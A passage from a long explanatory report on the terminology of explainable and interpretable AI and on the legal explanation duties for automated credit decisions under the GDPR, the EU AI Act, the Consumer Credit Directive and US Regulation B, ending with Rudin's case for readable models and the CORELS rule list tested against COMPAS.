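- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the procedure that trains the model, for example well enough to prove that it will always arrive at one solution.

The credit union's program is simulatable because an applicant can run its three rules in her head, which she could not do with the bank's network. A model between these extremes may be simulatable for a single decision but not as a whole. For example, a decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions for each applicant can have 1,024 end points. A loan officer could follow one applicant's path through it in a minute but could not keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore denies that rule lists, decision trees or linear formulas are inherently interpretable, and points out that a compact neural network may be more transparent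 than an unwieldy list of rules.

Decomposability can fail even in a short formula. In Lipton's example, the weight for vaccination in a linear formula for flu risk might be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. This is presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated. Someone who read the weight as the vaccine's effect could wrongly conclude that the vaccine raises the risk of flu.

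A model can also gain one of these properties by losing another. Linear models have algorithmic transparency, which deep neural networks lack. But to match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs that mean little to a reader, while the network can use the raw data. The common claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks is therefore true for algorithmic transparency but may be false for decomposability. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three forms of transparency. People who call human decision-makers interpretable because they can give reasons afterwards are using the word in its post hoc sense.

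Lipton concludes that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should first define the term. If the claim is about post hoc interpretability, they should also state an objective and show evidence that the method achieves it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still finds the concept "ill-defined", but it sorts its candidate models by Lipton's three forms. It keeps its standard decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth, which is a criterion readers can check.

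### Properties, and what people do with them

In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach list seventeen common terms, from "intelligibility" to "sensemaking", and criticize circular definitions such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it". They class transparency, interpretability and intelligibility as properties of a system; justification, evidence and insight as roles that information about the system can play; and reasoning, interpreting and comprehending as things people do with that information.

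They leave explainability off their list of properties and define it as a process in which a person reasons about transparent information, using what they already know, to reach an understanding. Decision trees show why they separate explainability from transparency. A drawing of a small tree is transparent, and a person who knows how to read it and what its inputs mean can work out why it gave a certain answer. A drawing of a very large tree is just as transparent, but most people can no longer reason about it. An algorithm can then do some of the reasoning for them, for instance by finding a similar case on a neighbouring branch where the outcome is different. This counterfactual explanation helps the person understand the decision without any change to the tree.

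Defining explainability as a process makes "this system has explainability" sound odd. One can keep the ordinary usage by saying that a system has explainability when the process succeeds for the audience in question.

### What counting words reveals

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) tried to measure how researchers used these words. Doran and his colleagues searched the 2007–2016 proceedings of conferences on computer vision, language processing, neural networks and cognitive science for strings such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh". Their abstract describes the corpus as paper titles, but they presumably searched the papers themselves. They also analysed the words within a twenty-word window around each mention, which would make little sense for titles.

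Cognitive scientists used the words most, which Doran and colleagues attributed to cognitive science's aim of explaining the mind. But the search also counted every sentence in which an author explained an experimental result, which is a weakness of the method. The neighbouring words are more informative. In language processing, "explain" often appeared near "features", "examples" and "words", and in neural-network research near "methods", "algorithms" and "results". Doran and colleagues inferred that researchers sometimes wanted to know how a system works and sometimes how it got from a particular input to its output. *Transparent AI* made much the same division eight years later.

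They responded with another set of terms. A system is "interpretable" if users can study and understand its mathematics, and "comprehensible" if it produces words or images that help users relate the output to the input. It is "truly explainable" only if it also does the reasoning and delivers a finished explanation. By that standard the credit union's program is not truly explainable, although all its applicants understand it. The study's data end before work on DARPA's programme began, so the study is evidence of how people used the words before then, not of how they use them now.

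A more recent survey covers 100 articles that report user studies. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, collected the definitions in these articles and found that they fell into three groups, for "explanation", "explainability" and "XAI". They then counted the main keywords in each group:

| Keyword | In definitions of explanation | In definitions of explainability | In definitions of XAI |
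|---|---|---|---|
| AI | not listed | 5 | 45 |
| ability | not listed | 7 | not listed |
| understand | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| decision | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| trust | not listed | not listed | 4 |

The word "ability" appears only under explainability, as one would expect if authors think of it as a property. The absence of "AI" under explanation also makes sense, because explanation predates computers. However, the figures do not prove that authors keep the three terms apart. They are raw counts, so a group with more definitions would have higher numbers, and some of the 45 mentions of "AI" may come from the name "explainable AI". Zhang and colleagues do distinguish the field from the property in their introduction, where XAI "arises" and explainability is "a vital property of AI systems".

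### Interpretability as a field

"Interpretability", like "explainable AI", can mean either a field of research or a property of a system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large review of mechanistic interpretability, uses the word in both senses. It defines interpretability as "the effort to understand what models learn" and why they behave as they do, which is a definition of the field. In one of its headings, "Interpretability-by-Design Methods for Intrinsic Interpretability", the word means a property that engineers can build into a model.

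Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also use the terms for both a field and a property. They call mechanistic interpretability a "field of study" and place it beside two other threads of interpretability research. In one, researchers try to build systems that are "interpretable by design", where "interpretable" describes the systems. In the other, researchers developed LIME, SHAP and similar methods to explain why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a model solves a general class of problems.

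By the review's definition, someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. This standard is demanding, but it is meant for engineers and scientists, not for a refused loan applicant, who has no use for the ability to redesign the network.

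### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The adjective causes difficulties of its own. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- In the narrow technical sense, it is research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, linking its input to its output through the values it computes in between.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes the inside of a model, such as its weights.
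- In the narrow cultural sense, it is any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is any research on the interpretability of AI, especially of language models.

Their example of the narrow technical sense is a discovery about how language models continue a repeating sequence. Given "ABABA", some components of the model find an earlier "A" and others identify what came after it, so the model predicts "B". A study that only found that one part of a network tends to be active when a text mentions money would be mechanistic only in the broad technical sense. Some researchers want an even stricter definition, which requires an explanation to trace the complete path from input to output. The explanation of "ABABA" would not qualify, because it does not cover how the model detects that the sequence repeats.

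According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah, then working on image networks, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to set his approach apart from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output and which many researchers had begun to distrust. He and his colleagues studied circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task. Several of them moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, which other researchers had been studying in similar ways since about 2016. The newcomers often came from outside the field, and many worried that AI could threaten human existence. Until mid-2023, they mostly published on blogs and forums. The established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their tools, but many later adopted the label themselves, as it attracted students and funders.

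By 2022, it was hard to tell from a paper's methods alone whether it counted as mechanistic interpretability. In a popular guide that year, Neel Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct". He classed activation patching as mechanistic. In this technique, researchers replace some of a network's internal values to see how the output changes. He did not count ROME, a paper on editing models, although it uses the same technique.

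None of the four senses describes a property of a model. If a company reports that it examined its system "using mechanistic interpretability", only the narrow technical sense implies that the company found out what causes the system's behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that few researchers still use such a strict definition, so the company should say what it did.

### Whether mechanistic interpretability belongs to XAI

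Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, place mechanistic interpretability on a branch of "the XAI tree". The tree first separates building models that are interpretable by design from interpreting black boxes. It then divides work on black boxes by whether the explanations are for non-specialists or for theorists, and mechanistic interpretability is on the theorists' side. They say they use "interpretability" and "XAI" interchangeably. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats mechanistic interpretability as a class of methods for gaining insight into large networks.

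On the other side, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits mechanistic interpretability with an organised account of AI systems, but describes "the divide-and-conquer methods of XAI" as providing explainability "only in specific contexts". Olah's original purpose also supports separating the two, since saliency methods are a standard part of XAI. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws a formal boundary by reserving the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the study of explanations that concern the model as a whole, refer to things that exist in it, trace causes from start to finish, and can be refuted.

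The case for separating mechanistic interpretability from XAI is the weaker one. *Unboxing the Black Box* notes that some XAI methods give insight into a model's overall behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that XAI works only in specific contexts. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have also returned to the saliency methods that Olah wanted to leave behind. The formal boundary is also unsettled. It excludes concept-based interpretability, in which researchers look for the parts of a network that correspond to a chosen human concept, but Sharkey and colleagues count this as one of the two main approaches within mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability is part of XAI if XAI is the field in which people develop and study methods for explaining AI systems, but not if XAI means only the production of explanations for users.

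Researchers similarly disagree about whether inherently interpretable models are part of XAI. DARPA counted them as part of it, and Vilone and Longo included "interpretable machine learning" among the search terms for their review of the field. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, reply that "Interpretable ML is not a subset of XAI". They argue that XAI grew out of attempts to approximate black boxes with simpler models, whereas interpretable machine learning has a separate history going back to early decision trees. They date the term XAI to about 2016, although van Lent and colleagues had used it in 2004. Their main concern is that surveys that treat the two as one field make explaining a black box look as good as replacing it with an interpretable model.

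These disputes matter for research funding and for deciding which literature to read, but they have little bearing on whether a system is explainable. Vilone and Longo left out methods that could help people understand a model if their inventors had designed them for another purpose, such as visualising data. A method can therefore make a system explainable without being counted as part of the field.

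### A substitution test

A reader can usually find out which notion a sentence refers to by replacing the word with each of these phrases in turn:

> Property: "that ___ can understand this system"
>
> Field: "research on understanding AI systems"

The grammar may need adjusting. The blank is for the audience.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) begins its abstract with the claim that, for AI systems in high-stakes applications, "ensuring their interpretability is essential". Here "interpretability" refers to a property of the systems. The claim keeps its meaning if it is reworded as "ensuring that people can understand these systems is essential", but not as "ensuring research on understanding them is essential", since a company could then comply by paying for a laboratory. The abstract does not say who has to understand the systems.

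The next sentence begins "Mechanistic Interpretability (MI) aims to reverse-engineer neural networks". Here the term must refer to the field, because a property can't have aims. Méloux and colleagues have moved from the property to the field within two sentences. The second sentence states only what the researchers are trying to do, though a hasty reader might conclude that mechanistic interpretability supplies the interpretability described as essential.

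Sharkey and colleagues use the term ambiguously when they write, "Interpretability promises greater assurances for AI systems". The sentence could mean that people can be surer of a system if they understand it (the property), or that research may one day make people surer of AI systems in general (the field). The abstract favours the second reading, since it attributes a similar promise to "progress in this field". The review also says that the field still has a considerable distance to go before it reaches most of its goals. A vendor could use the sentence to support a product only on the first reading.

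Researchers occasionally define explainability as an activity rather than a property of a system or a field of research. For example, *Explainable AI (XAI): A Systematic Meta-Survey* (2021) quotes a definition of explainability as "all actions to explain".

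## How regulators use the terms and what the law requires

The EU and US laws on automated credit decisions do not name LIME, SHAP or any other XAI method, and they seldom use the word "explainability". Their requirements take three forms. Some laws require a property of the system itself, which a company must build so that certain people can understand it. Some require the company to give a particular person an explanation, usually after a decision. Others require documents, such as instructions for use or a technical file.

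A company can satisfy one of these demands and fail another. The online bank could give an inspector detailed documentation of its network and still not help refused applicants understand the decision. The credit union's applicants understand its rules, but it may never have written a technical file. A vendor who says "our system meets the legal requirements on explainability" should therefore name the law, what it requires, and for whom.

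### The refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority.

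She based her complaint on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15(1)(h) gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed this right, because the agency had neither given CK the information nor adequately explained why it could not. CK then tried to enforce the decision, but the Vienna court hearing the enforcement case was unsure what the agency had to tell her. In February 2022 it put the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22.

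The agency might have replied that it only supplied a score and that the phone operator made the decision. The CJEU had already addressed this argument in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA. The Court held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*).

In CK's case, the Court held that the agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the description must let the person understand which of their data the agency used and how. It must also enable them to challenge the decision. The Court thus specified the audience (the person assessed), the aspect (which data the agency used and how) and the purpose (understanding and challenging the decision) in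 the form for stating a claim.

The word "actually" means, in effect, that the explanation must be faithful. If the online bank operated in the EU and told an applicant "Your income was too low" when her card balances were the cause, it would have described a principle it did not apply. A general brochure about credit scoring would also fail, because it would not tell her what the bank had done with her data.

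Dun & Bradstreet could not have met its duty by handing over the algorithm, because the Court held that an algorithm by itself is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The legal website Data Protection Hub summarises the judgment as ruling out both complex mathematical formulas and a full description of every step. The complete list of weights and inputs that Erasmus and colleagues count as an explanation of a neural network would therefore not satisfy this right, however accurate it was.

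The Court held that it could instead be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This describes a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term, and it left controllers (the organisations responsible for the data) free to explain in other ways. The sentence "with card balances $900 lower, we would have approved your loan" fits the suggestion well, but it might not be enough by itself because it leaves out the other data that the bank used. A safer letter would list the data, name the few inputs that mattered most, and add the counterfactual.

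The agency's other possible defence was trade secrets, which the Court did not order companies to reveal to customers. A controller that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. EU law also prohibits national provisions that, as a rule, deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Section 4(6) of the Austrian data protection act is such a provision, according to datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

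The judgment requires an explanation but allows any kind of model. It still affects the choice of model, because a company that cannot find out which principles its network applied to a customer cannot describe them to her.

### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the word "explainability" in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but do not bind anyone. Recital 27, which the commentary *Transparency Obligations* quotes, describes transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability" and makes people aware that they are dealing with an AI system. Recital 27 makes explainability one part of transparency, whereas many researchers treat the two words as synonyms.

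The AI Act's binding rules on transparency are in Article 13, which covers "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must make them "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use the systems, such as banks. The requirement therefore concerns a property of the system, its transparency to deployers.

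Article 13 also requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. This wording appears to allow a system without this ability, as long as deployers can interpret the output by other means.

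Interpreting an output requires less than understanding how the system produced it. A loan officer who reads "27%" can interpret it correctly if she knows that it is the estimated risk of default, that the bank refuses applicants above 25%, and that the estimate is unreliable for people with short credit histories. She does not need to know anything about the network's weights. Recital 72 sets the higher aim that deployers should be able to understand how the system works, but a recital cannot add a duty that the article does not contain.

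Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to mentioning XAI. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available "interpretation tools and methods". LIME and SHAP would fit this description, as would a well-written manual.

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) compared XAI with the proposed AI Act and found fundamental differences in what the two mean by transparency and explainability. They warned that regulation would not reliably lead to suitable technical practice unless the definitions matched. The final Act bears out their concern in one respect, because Article 13 refers to deployers interpreting a system's output, while researchers usually use "interpretability" to describe the model.

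Article 86 gives people the right to request an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, except for safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply.

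The explanation covers the decision and not only the model. The online bank's threshold for refusal is therefore plausibly a main element of each refusal, although it is not part of the network. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, goes further in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This would bring the article close to the standard in CK's case.

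### When Article 86 applies

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, so EU legislators postponed many of the rules shortly before that date in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027.

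The postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. It therefore delays Article 13, which is in Section 2, but not the right to an explanation in Article 86, which the AI Act Service Desk shows is in Chapter IX. Article 86 still follows the Act's general application date, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives as 2 August 2026, so the right formally already applies.

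Two other provisions make it doubtful that anyone can use the right yet:

- Article 86 concerns "high-risk" systems, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part. A refused applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which nobody postponed. However, Article 6 also exempts some systems on the list, and without it a deployer cannot tell which ones.
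- The Omnibus also amended Article 111(2), which exempts older systems. The Act now applies to operators of high-risk systems that entered the market or went into service before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if the design changes significantly from that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and the exemption is from the Act as a whole, not only from Chapter III.

The second provision is the more serious obstacle. If the date it refers to is 2 December 2027, every credit-scoring system now in use counts as an older system. Read literally, the text would then exempt private lenders from Article 86 for each of these systems, even after that date, until someone significantly changes the system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

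Two arguments support a narrower reading of the exemption. The phrase in Article 111(2) is ambiguous because Chapter III has several dates of application, the legislators having left its Section 4 on the original schedule of August 2025. The recital on the exemption is also about sparing providers new requirements and certificates for a design they have already sold. A lender can explain its decisions without redesigning anything, so a court could decide that the exemption was not meant to remove an individual's right to an explanation. Until a court does so, someone refused a loan would be unwise to rely on Article 86.

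Borrowers may not need Article 86, because its third paragraph says it applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, describes the article as lingering in the shadow of the GDPR, and Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring because consumer credit law already contains a right to an explanation. The phrase "to the extent" leaves some room for the article where other laws have gaps, for example when a person uses a score to make the final decision about a job applicant and the GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not apply.

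### Consumer credit in the EU

The other right is in Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

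This right applies more easily than the GDPR's because automated processing only has to be involved in the decision. The GDPR's rule concerns decisions made solely by automated means, although the SCHUFA judgment interprets this rule broadly. If the online bank had a loan officer confirm each of the network's refusals, it might argue that the GDPR right no longer applied, but it would still owe applicants an explanation under the directive.

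The directive also includes the explanation in a right to human intervention, so a lender needs staff who can handle requests. An employee who can rerun the network with altered figures and explain the results to an applicant could probably provide what the directive requires.

Unlike the AI Act, the directive applies whether or not the lender uses AI. Applying the credit union's three rules by program is automated processing, so if the credit union lent to consumers in the EU, it would owe them an explanation. Its application form already provides most of that explanation. The AI Act would probably not cover the program, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people.

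How much "logic" a lender must explain is less clear. Górski lists possibilities ranging from a bare statement that an AI system was involved to the formulas that turned the inputs into the output. Courts have disagreed about similar wording in the GDPR. An appeal court in Amsterdam required only the general weights, meaning the weight each factor has across all cases. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, argued for both the general weights and the reasons for the individual result. The CJEU's later judgment in CK's case supports the broader view, since a customer cannot learn from general weights how a company used her data. For example, if a lender refused an applicant because of her credit history, she would not learn this from being told that income has a weight of 50% across all applicants.

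The law may change again. The European Commission proposed the Omnibus as part of a package that would also amend the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that those amendments were still under negotiation when the changes to the AI Act became law.

### Reasons for refusal in American law

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to meet a qualifying score or its internal standards.

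The official commentary on Regulation B is more detailed than the European texts. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, which counts against the online bank's forty lines. Faithfulness is again a requirement. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.

However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The bank could send the single line "Utilisation of revolving credit" and probably comply, although the applicant would not learn that she would have got the loan if her balances had been $900 lower. American law requires a true and specific statement, while the CJEU requires an explanation that the person can understand and use.

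The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons, though it permits others. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Since these averages can differ, two lenders using the same model could lawfully give the same person different reasons. SHAP scores similarly depend on the average output used as the starting point.

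The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In a footnote, it warned that post hoc methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In 2023, it added that lenders may not pick the closest reason from the regulation's sample form if it does not reflect the real reason.

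In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars, which contained its official interpretation, including the warning about post hoc methods. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender still has to give specific and accurate reasons, whichever model it uses.

### International principles and bank supervision

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has an AI principle titled "transparency and explainability". Governments have endorsed it, but it does not bind companies. Under the principle, organisations that develop or operate AI should, "where feasible and useful", provide plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, so that the people affected can understand it. They should also give people who are adversely affected enough information to challenge the output. The principle uses "explainability" as a heading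 for information that people give to other people. An organisation whose model nobody can understand would not necessarily breach the principle, because it could reply that explaining the model was not feasible.

Bank supervisors have a different audience in mind, the bank's own staff. *Managing Explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, uses explainability to mean a property, the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human. It finds that few supervisors have rules specifically about explainability. Most rely on general guidance about model risk, which requires banks to document, validate and monitor their models, and so implicitly requires staff to understand them. Supervisors wrote much of this guidance with simpler models in mind.

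The paper describes XAI methods as useful but limited, and suggests that supervisors might let banks use a less explainable model that performs better if they manage the risks with other safeguards. This trade-off is reasonable when the aim is to keep a bank solvent, because limits on a model's use and close monitoring can protect the bank even if nobody fully understands the model. But the bank's monitoring does not protect a refused applicant in the same way. A bank could therefore satisfy its supervisor with a model whose individual decisions it cannot explain to its customers.

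### Scoring XAI methods against the AI Act

Because the laws name no methods, companies must work out which ones would help them comply. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived requirements for XAI methods from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product liability and the duty of company directors to check the plausibility of advice. They concluded that each area requires different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them, falling short mainly on the correctness of explanations and on estimates of how confident one can be in them.

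*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability (similar cases get similar explanations) and sparsity (an explanation uses few inputs). ChatGPT proposed the first ratings, and the researchers revised every one by consulting the literature. Separately, they translated the articles of the Act into required properties, weighting each 1 if it is mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if the law requires it only in part.

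The properties fall into three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A method's score for a group is the weighted average of its ratings, and its overall score for an article is the plain average of the groups:

group score = Σ(λ × s) / Σλ

Here λ is the legal weight of a property and s is the method's rating divided by 5. For Article 86, robustness consists of stability (weight 1) and resistance to manipulation (weight 0.5). Anchors, a method that finds a short if-then rule that is nearly always sufficient for the output, is rated 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness score is therefore (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33.

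The formula gives these results for Article 86. The tool DiCE searches for counterfactual explanations, and RuleSHAP extracts rules using SHAP scores.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Sparsity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

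SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires, with 0.76. Raising or lowering the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the rankings.

The scores are a weak guide to whether an explanation would satisfy the law. Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores do not prove compliance and that the ratings are meaningful only relative to the other methods. The scores depend on these ratings, which are expert judgments, but the sensitivity test varied only the weights, not the ratings. A method that lacks a property altogether is rated 1 and still gets 0.2. SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness applies only to exact Shapley values, not to the usual estimates.

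A more basic problem is that Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful" explanations, but no applicants took part in the study. Sovrano and colleagues deliberately left out how companies present explanations, because this varies between sectors and cultures. Sparsity is the only property in the table that relates to whether a person could follow the result. The forty-line letter could get the study's highest mark because it contained exact SHAP scores, while the counterfactual that the CJEU suggested would come from a lower-ranked method such as DiCE. A company can use the study's scores to choose a tool for producing information, but it still has to turn that information into something its customers understand.

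### Explanation and justification

Górski doubts that choosing a better tool would solve the problem. He argues that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with the law but the customer gains nothing. XAI methods arose to help developers find faults and improve models. Such a method might tell a customer that her age contributed 40% to a refusal, but she would still have little idea what to do.

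Górski proposes that the law should require a justification that sets out the facts of the case and the relevant provisions of the law and the contract, and argues from them that the decision is right. He compares this with how people expect a judge to give a reasoned judgment, not an account of which neurons fired while the judge was thinking. When a judge relies on an expert, it is not enough to write that the expert has decided, and by the same reasoning a bank should not merely refer to its credit-scoring system.

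A faithful explanation of some refusals by the online bank's network would be that the number of telephone numbers on file raised the estimated risk. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about a consumer's financial circumstances. To justify such a refusal, the bank would have to argue that the number of telephone numbers is such information, and it would probably fail. The customer would then have a legal argument that the attribution score alone did not give her.

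A justification without a faithful explanation carries the opposite danger. The bank could write that the applicant's debts were high relative to her income and that its lending policy calls for caution in such cases. This might all be true, and the policy sensible, even though the telephone numbers had tipped the decision. She would then contest reasons that had played no part in it. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write justifications from the output of XAI methods, with logical rules to guard against fabrication, and this would make it easier to produce convincing but unfaithful arguments.

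Górski is right that raw attribution scores are not enough, but this is more a reason to interpret "explanation" broadly, as he also recommends, than to replace it. Sovrano and colleagues note that in legal contexts an explanation answers a question in a way that helps its audience understand, and the CJEU already requires an explanation to be intelligible, describe what the company did, and enable the customer to challenge the decision. Górski adds that a challenge also needs a standard for judging the decision. The customer therefore needs a justification as well as an explanation, to know whether the bank was entitled to do what it did.

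### The duties compared

| Duty | What it demands | Audience | What the audience must be able to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An explanation on request | The person subject to an automated decision | Which of their data the company used and how, well enough to challenge the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An explanation on request, with human intervention | The consumer | The assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of the automated processing |
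| AI Act, Article 13 | A property and instructions for use | Deployers, such as a bank's staff | What the output means and how to use it appropriately |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation on request | The person affected by the decision | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 11 | A technical file | Authorities and assessors | How the system works as a whole and whether it meets the requirements |
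| Regulation B (US) | A statement of reasons | The refused applicant | The principal reasons, but not how or why they counted |
| OECD principle | Information, where feasible and useful; not binding | People affected by an output | The factors or logic behind it, and how to challenge it |
| Guidance on model risk for banks | Documents, validation and, by implication, a property | The bank's validators and its supervisor | How the model behaves, well enough to manage its risks |

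## Models simple enough to need no added explanation

A company that has to make a system explainable can use a model people can read, as the credit union does, or add an explanation method to one they can't, as the online bank does. An assessor should find out which approach a vendor has taken, because the two fail in different ways. An added explanation may be unfaithful to the model. A readable model avoids that problem, but its owner may keep the rules secret, there may be too many rules to follow, or the model may predict less accurately than a black box.

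### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models for high-stakes decisions whenever they can. Post hoc methods explain a black box with a simpler model, which she says must be wrong for some inputs. If it matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead and nobody would need the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a defendant or loan applicant cannot know whether hers is one of them. A readable model avoids this problem because people read the calculation itself.

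This argument applies only to explanation models that stand in for the whole black box. A statement about a single decision can be true without reproducing the model. If an employee of the online bank lowers the card balances in an application by $900, reruns the network and gets an approval, the resulting counterfactual explanation is correct, however complicated the network is. Rudin's objection to counterfactual explanations concerns their usefulness, not their truth. Several changes might reverse a refusal, such as paying off $5,000 of debt or finding a job that pays $500 more a week, and the lender does not know which would be easiest for the applicant.

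Her case therefore depends mostly on the factual claim that a readable model usually predicts about as well as a black box. She criticises a chart in DARPA's 2016 call for proposals that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, because its axes have no units and it isn't based on data. She also suggests two possible rules for governments. The first would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The second, weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task, a figure buyers can already ask vendors for.

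### Three rules against COMPAS

The best-known test of Rudin's claim concerns COMPAS, the proprietary score for predicting re-arrest. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, including Rudin, compared it with short lists of rules that their program, CORELS, learned from data. The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Within two years, 46% of them faced a new criminal charge.

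CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + 0.005 × number of rules

so an extra rule has to remove at least half a percentage point of error to earn its place. The program builds lists one rule at a time and abandons an unfinished list once it can prove that no way of completing it would beat the best list so far. When no unfinished lists remain, it has proved that its best list is optimal for the training data and the conditions it could choose from. On the Florida data, it most often arrived at this one:

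1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
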